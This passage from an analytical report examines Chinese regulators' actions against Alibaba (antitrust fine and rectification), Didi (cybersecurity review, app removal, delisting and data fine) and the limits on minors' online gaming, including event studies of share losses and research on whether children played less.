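In its decision, SAMR ordered Alibaba to stop restricting where merchants sold and promoted their goods. It also sent an "administrative guidance letter", the first in Chinese antitrust enforcement, whose 16 points went well beyond exclusive dealing. SAMR told Alibaba to notify it of mergers above the legal threshold, make its search and ranking algorithms neutral, and avoid unfairly high fees. Whenever Alibaba demoted a merchant in search results or removed its goods, it had to publicise the punishment promptly. SAMR also called on Alibaba to open its data and payment systems to other companies, although nobody had charged it with closing them.

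Alibaba had 15 days to report that it had corrected the violation and until 30 April 2021 to submit a rectification plan. It then had to send SAMR a compliance report by 31 December in each of the next three years. These reports were self-assessments, and SAMR only recommended that Alibaba inform the public about its compliance. But a company that must report every year to an agency with broad discretion has good reason to consult that agency before making important changes. Pekingnology expected the reports to create a regular channel for informal instructions.

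SAMR used the completed Alibaba case to put pressure on the whole industry, and other companies soon received similar treatment without a charge or an investigation. On 13 April, SAMR, the CAC and the tax authority summoned 34 internet companies and gave them a month to correct their own practices. The companies also had to publish pledges to obey the law, which SAMR posted on its website.

SAMR closed Alibaba's rectification on 30 August 2024, eight months after the last report was due. It announced that the company had ended its monopolistic practices (Cheng, 2024, *Alibaba completes antitrust compliance overhaul*). *Alibaba Wins Beijing's Approval, Ending Years-Long Scrutiny* (2024), a Bloomberg report carried by Caixin, interpreted the announcement as a signal of support for the internet sector.

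The platforms opened to each other much more slowly than exclusive contracts ended. Soon after the fine, Alibaba and Tencent agreed to launch Alibaba's discount app, Taobao Deals, inside WeChat, according to Wolters Kluwer's *China’s antitrust penalty for Alibaba*. But shoppers on Taobao and Tmall still could not pay with WeChat Pay, Tencent's rival to Alipay. China Policy's *Alibaba completes three-year state rectification and integrates WeChat Pay* reports little movement until late 2023, when the large companies were cutting weak businesses in a poor economy. It dates the integration to around the time of the sign-off. Commercial pressure may therefore have done as much as the letter to open the payment system.

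SAMR continued to supervise platforms after Alibaba's release. In December 2025 it said it would continue routine oversight of the major ones, with closer attention to harmful competitive practices (Caixin's *China Tightens Antitrust Oversight of Online Platforms* (2025)).

### What the case cost shareholders

The best estimate of the wider cost comes from *The Impact of Antitrust Enforcement on China's Digital Platforms* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025), an event study of Alibaba's shares in Hong Kong and New York. An event study estimates how a share would have moved with the market, subtracts that from its actual return, and adds up the differences over the days around an announcement to give the cumulative abnormal return. The paper does this for the opening of the investigation and for the penalty. It also measures abnormal returns over the whole investigation and compares them with those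 of JD.com, a rival online retailer, and of a broader group of competitors.

| Period | Alibaba | Competitors |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation announced, 24 December 2020 | −8.62% to −18.18% in Hong Kong; −8.32% to −13.91% in New York | Some rose, others showed no clear change |
| Penalty announced, 10 April 2021 | Up to +7.3% in Hong Kong and +9.19% in New York | JD.com fell |
| Whole investigation | −17% to −25% | JD.com −17.21% to −20.04%; broader group −8.12% to −12.2% |

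The fall in response to the investigation was to be expected. An event study from City University of Hong Kong also found that Chinese internet platforms lost significant value when antitrust investigations of them began. The rise after the penalty is more surprising, since companies' shares usually fall when a competition authority fines them. Alibaba's shares rose 6.5% in Hong Kong on Monday 12 April, the first trading day after the decision, according to Choi's *Alibaba investors collect US$39.6 billion in stock’s best rally since January*. That day's gain in market value was about fourteen times the fine.

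Khoo and his co-authors compared the US$2.78 billion fine with the value Alibaba had lost. In *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga*, their summary of the study, they put the fine at 4.2% of the loss around the two announcements and 1.8% of the loss over the whole investigation, much lower than the typical proportions in Europe and the United States. These percentages imply losses of about US$66 billion and US$154 billion, respectively.

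The US$154 billion figure comes from the upper end of the estimated range. It is roughly 24% of Alibaba's market value in December 2020, which SAMR put at RMB4.12 trillion, or about US$630 billion. If the true loss was 17%, Alibaba lost about US$107 billion, and the fine was 2.6% of that amount.

It is harder to establish how much of this loss the antitrust case caused. Financial regulators ordered Ant to restructure two days after SAMR announced its investigation, and interviewed Ant again on the day Alibaba's shares jumped. Alibaba owned about a third of Ant, so some of the measured movement may reflect news about Ant. JD.com was not a party to the case, yet its shares did almost as badly over the whole period, and the two companies' ranges overlap. Much of the US$154 billion loss was therefore probably part of a wider fall in Chinese online retail shares. The US$66 billion is a safer estimate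 of the loss from Alibaba's own case, though the news about Ant affects that figure too.

Khoo and his co-authors also estimated the effect on profits. They combined data from companies that resembled Alibaba in profitability and other traits into a "synthetic Alibaba", an estimate of how the company would have done without the investigation. By this comparison, the case lowered Alibaba's gross profit margin, the part of revenue left after the direct cost of sales, by 7% to 9%. They take this as a sign that enforcement may have curbed the anti-competitive conduct. The drop could also reflect Alibaba's response to the case. The chief financial officer, Maggie Wu, told investors that the company had set aside billions of yuan a year in extra spending to support merchants, and Zhang said it would waive more of their fees. Those measures would reduce margins even if exclusivity had never added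 much to Alibaba's profits.

### Why uncertainty hurt more than the fine

Khoo and colleagues attribute the rise in Alibaba's share price to the end of uncertainty. When SAMR opened the case, investors did not know which year's sales it would base a fine on, whether it would count foreign sales, or whether it would also confiscate profits. The law gave little guidance on what makes an offence more or less serious, and officials' political or career concerns might also have affected the result. Investors therefore allowed for very bad outcomes, and the decision ruled most of them out.

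Uncertainty about the fine cannot alone explain losses this large, because the legal maximum of 10% of domestic sales was about US$7 billion, roughly a tenth of even the smaller estimate of the losses. Investors must have feared something worse, such as large confiscations, limits on Alibaba's main business or a lasting loss of official favour. Tsai addressed this fear on the investor call, saying that the authorities had "fully endorsed and affirmed" the platform business model and that Alibaba was pleased to put the matter behind it.

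The share price is also a clue to what exclusivity was worth, because it rose even though the decision made the ban on "choose one of two" final. Either investors had already assumed the practice would end, or they agreed with Zhang, who told them, "We don't rely on exclusivity to retain our merchants."

A regulator can cause a loss of this kind before it has proved anything, by announcing an investigation. This gives it great leverage over a listed company and helps explain why Alibaba chose a quick settlement over a hearing. But the loss can also spread to other firms. JD.com's shares fell when SAMR fined Alibaba, its main competitor, and the researchers attribute the fall to fear of wider scrutiny. If investors mark down an offender's rivals too, those rivals learn little from the loss about how to behave.

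### Whether the practice ended, and who took Alibaba's customers

Formal exclusivity very probably ended. SAMR explicitly banned it, reviewed Alibaba's reports for three years and had publicly committed to eliminating it. Alibaba's competitors also had to give up exclusive arrangements in 2021, according to EMARKETER's *Is Alibaba losing its dominance in China?* (2021), so Alibaba had less reason to risk a second case to keep up with them.

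There is less evidence about informal pressure. Most of the original demands were oral, and a merchant may struggle to tell whether Alibaba has demoted its goods as a punishment or because fewer people want them. Pekingnology predicted at the time that Alibaba would find other ways to "incentivize" merchants. The duty to publicise punishments should have made covert ones riskier, but the agency that officially stated that the conduct had stopped had also supervised the correction. A survey of merchants before and after the decision would be better evidence.

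Alibaba's market share fell, but the timing suggests that SAMR was not the main reason. The research firm eMarketer put Alibaba's share of Chinese online retail at 78% in 2015 and projected 51% for 2021 (Tech Wire Asia, 2021). In August 2021 it cut its estimate for that year to 47.1%, the first time it had put Alibaba below half. The cut followed disappointing sales figures for 2020, and SAMR did not open its investigation until the last week of that year. SAMR's series, which uses a different measure, shows a fall of more than 14 percentage points between 2015 and 2019, while "choose one of two" was in full use.

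Competition accounts for most of that decline. EMARKETER found that Alibaba had lost customers mainly to Pinduoduo, which attracted bargain hunters with low prices and game-like features. Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, and its competitor Kuaishou sold goods through short videos and live broadcasts. Exclusive contracts with famous brands did little to protect Alibaba from companies that offered cheaper goods or a different way of shopping. Alibaba's sales were still growing, but more slowly than the whole market. EMARKETER projected sales of US$1.209 trillion for 2021, up from US$1.042 trillion the year before.

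The investigation may still have sped up the decline. Once merchants such as Galanz could list on Pinduoduo without losing their place in Tmall's search results, Pinduoduo could offer better-known brands. We cannot tell from market shares alone how much of Pinduoduo's success came from this change. A researcher would need to compare the brands Alibaba had bound to exclusivity with similar brands it had not.

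Later changes look like ordinary competition. EMARKETER's *Retail Ecommerce Sales Share in China Will Stay Flat* (2025) forecast little movement between 2024 and 2026, with Douyin gaining the most. Euromonitor's *Retail E-Commerce in China* describes JD.com and Douyin's owner, ByteDance, as gaining share faster while Alibaba turned to rapid local delivery. That move set off a costly contest with Meituan and JD.com. *Alibaba risks deepening $100 billion rout as turf war heats up* (Yu, 2025) reports that competition in food delivery had taken about US$100 billion off Alibaba's market value by July 2025. That is more than the US$66 billion lost around SAMR's two announcements.

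## Reviewing Didi and removing its apps

The CAC began its case against Didi under a procedure for vetting purchases of network equipment and ended it with a fine for privacy violations. In the meantime it kept Didi's apps out of Chinese app stores, and it never published its findings on national security. SAMR, by contrast, had fined Alibaba under a law that covered the company's conduct, and it published its reasons.

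### What a cybersecurity review is

Until 2021, cybersecurity reviews covered purchases by operators of critical information infrastructure, the networks on which a country's economy or security depends. Under rules from 2020, officials asked whether a new product or service could let outsiders damage or control such a network, steal its data or interrupt its supplies. DigiChina's *CAC Announces ‘Cybersecurity Review’ of Ride-Hailing Giant Didi, Just After Its IPO* (2021) explains that a review would normally finish within 45 days and that the penalties were small. An operator might have to stop using the product and pay a fine of up to ten times its price, and the staff responsible could be fined RMB10,000 to RMB100,000. The rules did not cover share listings. Zhang writes in *The Didi Case and the Party’s Influence over Data Enforcement* that the CAC's use of the procedure against Didi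 surprised many people.

Didi's data could still plausibly matter to national security. Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company could in theory see the addresses and travel history of many government employees, and that it might have had to share such data with American regulators. Anyone holding those records could infer who works at a ministry and whom they visit. Didi also made its own digital maps, and its dashboard cameras recorded video of the streets. Seven agencies later inspected the company on site. SHINE's *Changing gears as Didi gets nod to resume new user registration* lists among them the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Natural Resources, which regulates mapping.

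It is less clear how a listing would have exposed the data, since a company that sells shares in New York does not hand over its trip records. In December 2021 the US Securities and Exchange Commission adopted rules requiring foreign companies to open their books to the inspectors who oversee auditors. But Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, writing in DigiChina's *Unpacking the DiDi Decision* (2022), was not sure the commission would have asked Didi for anything sensitive.

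### From a private warning to the app stores

Before the listing, CAC officials apparently raised concerns about the security of Didi's network and the sensitivity of its map data. They advised the company to wait until it had completed a thorough internal review (Fortune, 2021, citing the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Financial Times*). A person close to Didi told the *Journal* that the company went ahead because investors were pressing for a big payout (Euronews, 2021). Didi told Reuters that it had not known an investigation was coming (Munroe, Sun and Murdoch, 2021). Both accounts may be true, because the CAC could have advised a delay without telling Didi that it would investigate.

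Didi's shares began trading on 30 June 2021. On Friday 2 July the CAC announced the review in a single paragraph and told Didi to stop registering new users while the review lasted. On Sunday it ordered app stores to remove Didi's main app, accusing the company of collecting personal information illegally. Inside Privacy notes that this order was separate from the review and cited only the Cybersecurity Law. Lawfare reported that regulators ordered the removal of 25 more Didi apps on 9 July.

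The CAC also opened reviews of the recruitment site Boss Zhipin and two truck-booking apps run by Full Truck Alliance, and barred them from taking new users (Caixin (2021)). Their owners had also recently listed in the United States, which suggests the CAC was worried about American listings by data-rich companies in general, not only about Didi's disobedience.

An app removal takes effect much faster than a fine. The CAC only has to instruct the companies that run the app stores, without first proving a case. It asserted a violation in its notice of 4 July but did not list what Didi had done until more than a year later. Meanwhile Didi was losing business, and only the CAC could lift the restriction.

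DiDi (2021) told investors that passengers who already had the app could keep using it. This spared the public most of the disruption that closing Didi would have caused, which made the order easier for the government to keep in place. Didi could not get around the order through WeChat and Alipay, because its mini-apps there were also closed to new customers, according to the South China Morning Post.

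### Customers, rivals and the share price

Didi's competitors moved quickly. *A year after Didi removed from the app store, nothing has changed* (Li and Wu) reports that the ride-hailing company T3 raised RMB7.7 billion within three months, and that Meituan revived a neglected taxi app and texted former users to offer free rides. Alibaba's mapping app Gaode, which passes passengers on to several ride-hailing companies, announced a record of more than 200 million users on 1 October 2021 (The Low Down). Alibaba and Meituan, two of the beneficiaries, were themselves targets of the crackdown.

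Didi lost business slowly. Its market share fell from 90% before the clampdown to 70% between March and August 2022, according to Caixin's *Didi Gets Green Light to Sign Up New Users* (2023). Li and Wu put the loss in the first quarter of 2022 at about 5 million rides a day, or 20%. Revenue from Didi's Chinese transport business was already 15% lower in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier, according to DiDi (2022). It fell a further 22% over 2022, though Covid restrictions also kept people at home that year.

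Didi still dominated the market after a year without new users. Many drivers stayed because their Didi ratings had taken months or years to build and helped them get better trips. One driver who had tried Gaode told Li and Wu that he once received only 12 yuan for a 26-yuan ride. The transport authorities also held Didi's rivals back in September 2021, when they summoned 11 ride-hailing companies and told them to stop "competing viciously". A younger company that depended on a steady supply of new users would have suffered much sooner.

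Didi's shareholders lost money within days. The company sold its shares at US$14 and they reached US$16.40 before the crackdown, but by 12 July they were trading at US$11.70 (Chan 2021). In May 2022 Didi was worth about US$7.2 billion, down from US$80 billion around the time of the listing, according to Reuters' *China's Didi faces rocky path to growth after winning U.S. delisting nod*. The eventual fine was less than 2% of that US$73 billion loss. Only part of the loss was due to the CAC's actions, because the figure also includes the general fall in Chinese technology shares, which the event study of Alibaba removed.

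### Leaving New York

Didi announced in December 2021 that it would leave the New York Stock Exchange and seek a listing in Hong Kong. It halted the Hong Kong plan after failing to meet data security requirements, according to Shen (2022). In May 2022 the company told shareholders that it could complete the review only if it left New York. Until then it could not restore its 26 apps or sign up new users, the South China Morning Post reported.

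On 23 May, about 96% of shareholders voted for the delisting. Didi called it voluntary, but its owners were choosing between giving up the public market for their shares and keeping shares in a company that could not sign up new customers. The CAC used its control over access to the apps to get Didi to reverse a listing that the agency had no formal power to prevent.

### The fine and the 16 violations

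On 21 July 2022 the CAC fined Didi RMB8.026 billion (US$1.2 billion) and fined its chief executive, Cheng Wei, and its president, Liu Qing, RMB1 million each. An unnamed CAC official described 16 violations under eight headings in a statement that appears in English in *Chinese Authorities Announce $1.2B Fine in DiDi Case, Describe ‘Despicable’ Data Abuses* (Webster, 2022).

| What the CAC said Didi had done | Pieces of information |
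|---|---|
| Took screenshots from users' photo albums | 11.96 million |
| Collected clipboard contents and lists of installed apps | 8.32 billion |
| Collected too much about passengers: faces | 107 million |
| – age groups | 53.5 million |
| – occupations | 16.3 million |
| – family relationships | 1.38 million |
| – home and work addresses | 153 million |
| Collected precise locations when it did not need them, for example while the app ran in the background | 167 million |
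| Collected drivers' educational history | 142,900 |
| Stored drivers' identity numbers without encryption | 57.8 million |
| Analysed passengers' travel intentions without clearly telling them | 53.98 billion |
| – their home cities | 1.54 billion |
| – their business trips and holidays | 304 million |
| Repeatedly asked ride-sharing passengers for irrelevant phone permissions | no count |
| Explained 19 purposes for handling data inaccurately or unclearly | no count |

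The CAC put the total at 64.7 billion pieces of information, but more than four-fifths were analyses of where passengers meant to travel. A ride-hailing company has an ordinary business reason to predict trips, and Didi's offence there was failing to tell people clearly that it was doing this. The face images and unencrypted identity numbers are a more serious matter, though they make up a tiny part of the total.

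The Personal Information Protection Law allows a fine of up to 5% of the previous year's revenue. Didi's revenue in 2021 was RMB173.8 billion, so the maximum fine was RMB8.69 billion, and the CAC imposed 92% of that. The two executives paid the maximum for individuals, as Reed Smith's *Extraterritorial application of China’s law to a non-China entity* (2022) notes. SAMR had been more lenient with Alibaba, fining it less than half of the legal maximum.

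The ceiling on the fine also depended on which year's revenue the CAC used. If it had used the last full year before its investigation began, as SAMR did with Alibaba, the ceiling would have been 5% of Didi's 2020 revenue, or RMB7.09 billion, which is less than Didi paid. Didi could afford the fine, with about RMB57 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of 2021.

### Laws newer than the review

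The CAC opened its review of Didi in July 2021. The Data Security Law took effect that September and the Personal Information Protection Law in November, but the CAC punished Didi under both, along with the 2017 Cybersecurity Law. A CAC official explained that Didi's violations had begun in June 2015 and were still going on, so the company had broken each law from the day that law took effect.

That reasoning works for anything Didi did after November 2021. It implies that the company kept breaking the law during the inspection, and the CAC did say that Didi had failed to correct its practices fully when told to. But the agency counted seven years of data and cited that duration as a reason for severity. It did not say how much of the data Didi had handled under the new laws. Zhang concludes that the CAC seems to have violated the principle against applying laws retroactively.

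In the DigiChina forum, Mingli Shi makes the same objection and adds that the two other laws cap fines at much lower amounts. The newest law therefore made a penalty this large possible. Shi also questions whether that law lets the CAC enforce it alone, since it has the agency coordinate other departments. A court might have settled these points, but Didi said it "sincerely accepts" the decision and was grateful for the review (DiDi (2022)).

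### What the CAC withheld

The CAC official said the review had also found data handling that seriously affected national security. The official accused Didi of refusing regulators' clear demands, pretending to comply and maliciously evading supervision. The CAC gave no details, saying they involved national security.

Lawyers could only guess at the rest. Morgan Lewis' *Cyberspace Administration of China Issues Statement on Didi’s $1.2B Fines* (2022) suggests that Didi might have sent sensitive data abroad, or tried to, without clearance. Lu wondered whether the "evasion" referred to Didi's data or only to its rushed share sale, which the CAC's statement does not mention. Jamie Horsley of Yale Law School, in the same forum, contrasts the CAC's statement with SAMR's detailed decision on Alibaba and argues that other companies could not tell which of Didi's actions had prompted which response.

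The authorities lifted the ban on new users on 16 January 2023, almost six months after the fine. Zhu and Yang (2023) reported in *China lifts 18-month ban on new Didi users as tech crackdown wanes* that the authorities were also about to let Didi's apps back into the stores. Didi said it had dealt with the security problems and carried out a "comprehensive rectification". That statement and the CAC's approval are the main public evidence that the company changed how it handles data, but neither includes details of the changes.

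### A review before every foreign listing

On 10 July 2021, ten days after Didi's listing, the CAC proposed to extend its review rules to foreign share sales. The final version took effect on 15 February 2022. *Cybersecurity Review Measures (Revised)*, translated by Creemers and Webster (2022), requires any platform with personal information on more than a million users to apply for a review before it files listing papers with a foreign exchange. Didi was far above that threshold, with 377 million users in China alone.

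Reviewers must now consider whether a listing could let a foreign government influence, control or misuse a company's data, a concern also relevant to later controls on AI technology leaving China. The rules also gave a clear basis for two things the CAC had done to Didi. Officials can start a review themselves if they think a company's data handling may affect national security and the Party's cybersecurity commission approves, and the company must take whatever precautions the review requires while it is under way. Difficult cases can go to a special procedure that generally lasts up to 90 working days, but officials can extend it, and time spent supplying extra documents does not count toward the limit.

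At first, it was unclear whether the review rules covered Hong Kong listings. In *China Issued New Measures for Cybersecurity Review in 2022*, White & Case interpreted the wording as excluding them, though officials could still choose to review one. According to Feng's *China’s foreign listing regulations that mandate cybersecurity reviews apply to Hong Kong*, the CAC then posted expert opinions on its website that Hong Kong listings were covered.

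Lawfare cites Zou Xiaodong, a Chinese cybersecurity expert, who saw the new reviews as a natural result of China's maturing data rules. The draft appeared so soon that the CAC may well have already been preparing the change, but Didi's listing very probably determined when the draft came out.

### Testing an informal warning

Didi seems to have treated the CAC's advice as optional, and legally it was. Its mistake was to consider only the regulator's power over the listing. Chinese officials had been able to halt Ant's share sale in Shanghai. The CAC could not stop Didi's in New York, but it could cut off the customers on whom the value of the shares depended. A company that receives such advice has to consider everything else the regulator controls, and may also have to guess how serious the advice is. Published accounts of the warning rely on anonymous sources, who say officials suggested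 a delay rather than demanded one.

Going ahead also led American investors to sue Didi, alleging that it had hidden problems with its cybersecurity compliance. In June 2026 a federal judge approved a US$740 million settlement (Bloomberg Law's *Didi’s $740 Million IPO Investor Settlement Gets Court Approval*, 2026), about a sixth of the money Didi raised in New York. Didi denied wrongdoing and said it had settled to avoid the cost and disruption of further litigation (Yicai Global's *Chinese Ride-Hailer Didi Agrees to Pay USD740 Million*). A company in this position can disclose a private warning and risk spoiling its share sale, or keep quiet and risk a lawsuit if the regulator acts. Waiting for the CAC's approval would have delayed the pre-IPO investors' payout but probably cost them far less.

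## Limiting children's gaming

The limits on children's gaming applied to every company that ran an online game in China, unlike the actions against Ant, Alibaba and Didi, which each dealt with one company. The regulator did not have to accuse any company of an offence. Its stated aim, which researchers can check, was to stop under-18s from becoming addicted to games and to protect their health. Researchers can therefore consider separately whether a government is willing to impose a rule, whether companies obey it, and whether it achieves its aim.

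### From 13.5 hours a week to three

The National Press and Publication Administration (NPPA), which licenses video games, issued the first nationwide limits in October 2019. From that November, companies could let minors play for up to 90 minutes on weekdays and three hours on weekend days and public holidays, but not between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. A stricter notice, issued on 30 August 2021 and effective two days later, allowed minors to play only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays. Xiao (2021), in *People’s Republic of China Legal Update*, calculates that the maximum in a normal week fell from 13.5 hours to three, a cut of 78%.

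No earlier curfew in China or South Korea had banned gaming on school days altogether. South Korea had barred under-16s from online games between midnight and 6 a.m. since 2011, and researchers had found that the curfew neither reduced internet use nor lengthened sleep. The South Korean government announced the end of its curfew less than a week before China tightened its own.

The NPPA said it was responding to parents. In an interview carried by Zhengzhou Daily (2021), an official said many parents had complained that gaming was harming their children's studies and health, and had asked for tighter limits. The agency allowed three hours rather than none because some parents and teachers thought moderate play was acceptable. Xiao points out that nobody had yet studied what parents, teachers and children thought of the 2019 rule, so the evidence of public demand comes mainly from the regulator.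 Still, parents are more likely to welcome limits on children's gaming than the cancellation of a share listing.

Tencent had some warning. *Amid Tough New Rules on Minors Gaming, NetEase Says Less Than 1%* (Cheng, 2021) reports that a state newspaper attacked games as "spiritual opium" early in August 2021 and singled out Tencent's biggest title, Honor of Kings. Tencent promptly set limits stricter than the 2019 rule required, but the NPPA went further. China Daily reported that on 8 September the Party's publicity department, the NPPA, the CAC and the culture ministry held a regulatory interview with Tencent, its main rival NetEase and other game companies.

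### How companies enforce the limits

Players must register with their real name and identity details, which the game checks against a national system run by the NPPA. If the details belong to a minor, the game logs the player out when the permitted hour ends and blocks new logins until the next one begins. Under the 2019 rule, companies could offer unregistered players a free trial of up to an hour every 15 days. The 2021 notice, as translated by Sabio in *Notice of the State Administration of Press, Publication, Radio and Television*, banned this guest mode and told publishing officials at every level to inspect companies more often.

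The companies therefore do most of the enforcement, and officials check their work. The NPPA examined more than 10,000 games in 2020 and admonished over 50 companies, according to Xinhua's *China tightens measures to prevent online gaming addiction among minors* (2021).

The system can identify an account's registered owner but not who is playing. According to Xiao, children can get around it by using an account that a parent has lent them or forgotten to log out of, or by buying an adult's account online. Some companies use facial recognition to detect children using adults' accounts, but the notice does not require it. The rule does not cover offline games or games on foreign servers.

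### Nine months without new licences

Licensing gave the NPPA more power over companies than the time limits did, because nobody may sell a game in China without its licence. The NPPA had usually approved 80 to 90 games a month, but after approving 87 in July 2021 it approved no more until April 2022, when it published a list of 45. Neither Tencent nor NetEase was on the April list (Bloomberg, *China Ends Game Freeze by Approving First Titles Since July*, 2022). Tencent received its first major licence in 18 months in November 2022, according to Hong Kong Free Press (2022).

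Companies could still submit games during the freeze, and officials told them what to change. According to a Reuters report in the Cyprus Mail (2022), a source at a studio part-owned by Tencent said Tencent had asked the studio to remove English words from a game, avoid the colour red and drop terms such as "headshots" and "death". The studio also delayed the game's foreign release in case officials saw it as a way around the rules. None of this had anything to do with how long children played, but a regulator that can withhold a licence for one reason can use the delay to get other things it wants.

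Like the ban on new users at Didi, the freeze stopped growth but let existing business continue. It was hardest on small studios, which had few older games to bring in revenue. About 14,000 gaming-related firms closed during those months, according to the business registry company Tianyancha. The freeze probably caused only some of these closures, since the count includes merchandising and advertising firms and there is no figure for a normal period to compare it with. Analysts told Reuters that the NPPA lifted the freeze partly because companies had complied and partly because of the economic damage. One industry executive attributed the decision to concern about jobs.

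### What Tencent and NetEase lost

The time limits themselves cost the two largest companies very little. Tencent (2021) compared September 2021, the first month under the new rule, with September 2020.

| Minors' share of Tencent's domestic games | September 2020 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Time played | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Receipts | 4.8% | 1.1% |

If adults' spending did not change, these shares imply that Tencent lost just under 4% of its domestic game receipts, or roughly RMB1.2 billion a quarter. This was less than 1% of its total revenue. The true loss was probably smaller, because some of the children's spending will have moved to adults' accounts. Domestic game revenue still rose by 5% in the third quarter, although the new rule applied only in the last month of that quarter.

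NetEase's American shares fell by 3.4% on the day of the notice, and Tencent's fell by 1.1%. The next day, NetEase told investors that less than 1% of its revenue came from minors and that it was "in full support" of the limits. In the last quarter of 2021, the first full quarter under the rule, its game revenue was 29.8% higher than a year earlier, according to Pandaily's *NetEase's Game Revenue Increases by 29.8% YoY in Q4 Last Year*.

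*The Impact of the 2021 Notice on Online Mobile Games* (Bao, 2024), an undergraduate thesis at NYU Shanghai, used an event study and found no significant effect on the share returns of four Chinese game companies. Its test period began on 12 August, after the "spiritual opium" article, so it would miss any earlier losses.

The licence freeze was potentially much more expensive, because it also delayed games for adults. Mobile World Live gives the freeze too much weight in explaining Tencent's revenue growth in the last quarter of 2021, which was the slowest since the company listed in 2004. Tencent had already warned in November that the economy and new rules in other industries were hurting its advertising business, and games that already had a licence kept earning money throughout the freeze.

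So the 2021 notice is good evidence that the Chinese government was willing to impose a rule that a successful industry had not asked for, but weaker evidence that it would accept a large loss to do so.

### Did children play less?

Tencent's figures suggest that the company obeyed the rule. They are a weaker measure of how much children played, because a child using a parent's account is counted as an adult. Two independent studies tried to measure behaviour more directly, and their results appear at first to contradict each other.

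Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023), in *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment*, used records from Unity, a company whose software many studios use to build games. The records cover 7.04 billion hours of play in China from August 2019 to January 2020, the eleven weeks on either side of the 2019 rule. They include about 2.4 billion player profiles, more than China's population, because someone who plays two games has two profiles. Wang tested the 2021 rule with a national household survey in *Restricting Video Games in China*, a University of Delaware working paper. Wang used difference-in-differences, comparing the change among students under 18 with the change among those aged 18 and 19, whom the rule did not cover.

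| | Zendle and colleagues | Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Main rule tested | 2019 limits | 2021 limits |
| People covered | Players of all ages, with ages unknown | High-school students aged 16 to 19 |
| Source | Automatic game records | Students' own estimates, 2020 and 2022 |
| Measure | Share of profiles playing at least four hours a day, six days a week | Minutes a day online for any purpose |
| Result | Rose from 0.77% to 0.88% | 56 minutes fewer, or 21% |

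Zendle and colleagues do not interpret the rise in heavy play as a backlash. They had decided in advance that only a doubling or halving of the odds would matter in practice, and heavy play rose more in several countries without such a rule, including Poland and Sweden. They also followed 10,000 profiles that were active in all 22 weeks and again found no fall.

The main problem is that the researchers could not identify which players were minors. Suppose children made up 6.4% of heavy players, the same as their share of playing time at Tencent. If all of them had stopped playing heavily, the overall rate of heavy play would have dropped only from 0.77% to about 0.72%. Even a completely successful rule would then have fallen far short of the halving the researchers were looking for, and an ordinary change in adults' habits could have hidden its effect. They acknowledge that children may have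 played less while adults played more, but still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation, which is a firmer conclusion than the data support.

At reviewers' suggestion, the team also checked the 2021 rule. The share of profiles with heavy play rose again, from 0.44% to 0.59%. This is slightly stronger evidence, because the weeks before the rule included most of the school summer holidays, when children have more time to play. But it has the same weakness, because adults still account for most of the play.

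Wang's study includes students' ages, but it relies on their memory and on a small sample of 1,360 students across two surveys. The surveys recorded total time online, but for gaming they recorded only whether students played at all and whether they played daily. Before the rule, an average of 58% of minors played, and that share then fell by about 11 percentage points relative to the older students. Daily gaming also fell, but that result is less certain.

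Most of the estimated 56-minute effect comes from the older students spending more time online. Adding Wang's averages for phones and computers, minors went from about 256 minutes a day online in 2020 to 237 in 2022, while the older students went from about 272 to 328. The estimate captures the rule's effect only if minors' time online would otherwise have risen as much as the older students' did. The two groups had followed similar paths in earlier surveys, but those surveys measured internet use differently, and the 2020 and 2022 surveys both took place during the pandemic.

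Wang also calculates that a typical high-school student would have had to cut gaming by about 48 minutes a day to obey the new rule. The estimated fall in total internet use is larger, so either students also cut back on other online activities or the estimate is somewhat too high.

Both studies can be right about the part of the market they cover. Unity's records come mostly from small studios, which are less able to check ages and attract less attention from officials than Tencent does. A child shut out of Honor of Kings might have moved to one of their games. Bao's thesis offers some support for this, as it found that after the 2021 notice, downloads fell for popular games with strict age checks and rose for games with weak ones. But downloads do not show who was playing or for how long, and many of the games with weak checks were paid or imported games that differed from the stricter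 ones in other ways.

Some children also got around the login checks by using a parent's account. Wang cites reports from parents and students that about a third of minors did this. According to an industry report Wang cites, the share of minors who played less than three hours a week, or not at all, rose from 68% to 75% after the rule took effect. About a quarter still played at least three hours, the legal maximum for a normal week. The evidence points to a real but partial fall in children's gaming, with large companies complying much more fully than families did.

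### No visible gain in grades or health

Reducing play was meant to bring other benefits. Wang looked for improvements in study time, class rank, exercise and self-rated health, and found none that could be distinguished from chance. Students did not switch to short videos, but they may have filled the time with something equally idle offline. Happiness and life satisfaction fell by about a quarter of a standard deviation (the usual spread between students), though Wang treats this result as suggestive because the sample was small.

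Class rank is a crude measure, since students placed themselves on a five-point scale, so Wang also examined scores from a practice university entrance exam that 19,203 final-year students in the city of Binzhou took in January 2022. The limits stop applying at 18, so if gaming damages schoolwork, scores should fall with each month past that age. Most estimates suggested such a decline, but they were too imprecise to rule out no effect.

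Both tests could have missed a modest benefit, and neither could measure the effects of growing up without a gaming habit. So far, the government has changed how companies behave and, to some extent, how children spend their evenings, but without any demonstrated improvement in children's health or education.

### The spending limits of December 2023

On 22 December 2023, well after the wider crackdown had eased, the NPPA published draft rules on spending in online games. Article 18 would have required games to cap how much players could spend and banned rewards for logging in every day. Article 17 would have stopped games from forcing players into combat, which confused the industry because its multiplayer games consist mostly of combat. Caixin's *China Drafts Rules to Tighten Limits on Monetization for Online Games* (2023) reported that the spending caps would apply to players of any age.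 The draft therefore extended beyond children to adults, who by Tencent's figures supplied about 99% of the company's domestic game receipts.

Tencent's shares fell by 12% that day and NetEase's by almost 25% (Lim, 2024, *Beijing reportedly removes a key official responsible for video games*). The losses came to nearly US$80 billion. The next day the NPPA promised to "carefully study" the public's views, particularly on those two articles, and on Christmas Day it approved 105 new games, including some from Tencent and NetEase (Fortune, 2023). Reuters then reported, citing five anonymous sources, that the authorities had removed Feng Shixin, head of the publishing unit in the Party's publicity department, but the *South China Morning Post* suggested that Feng had stepped down.

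The consultation closed on 22 January 2024, and by the next morning the draft had disappeared from the NPPA's website. Analysts found this unusual because such drafts normally stay online after a consultation ends (Ye, 2024, *China regulator removes draft video game rules from website; shares jump*). The agency gave no reason. Shares in both companies rose more than 4% that morning.

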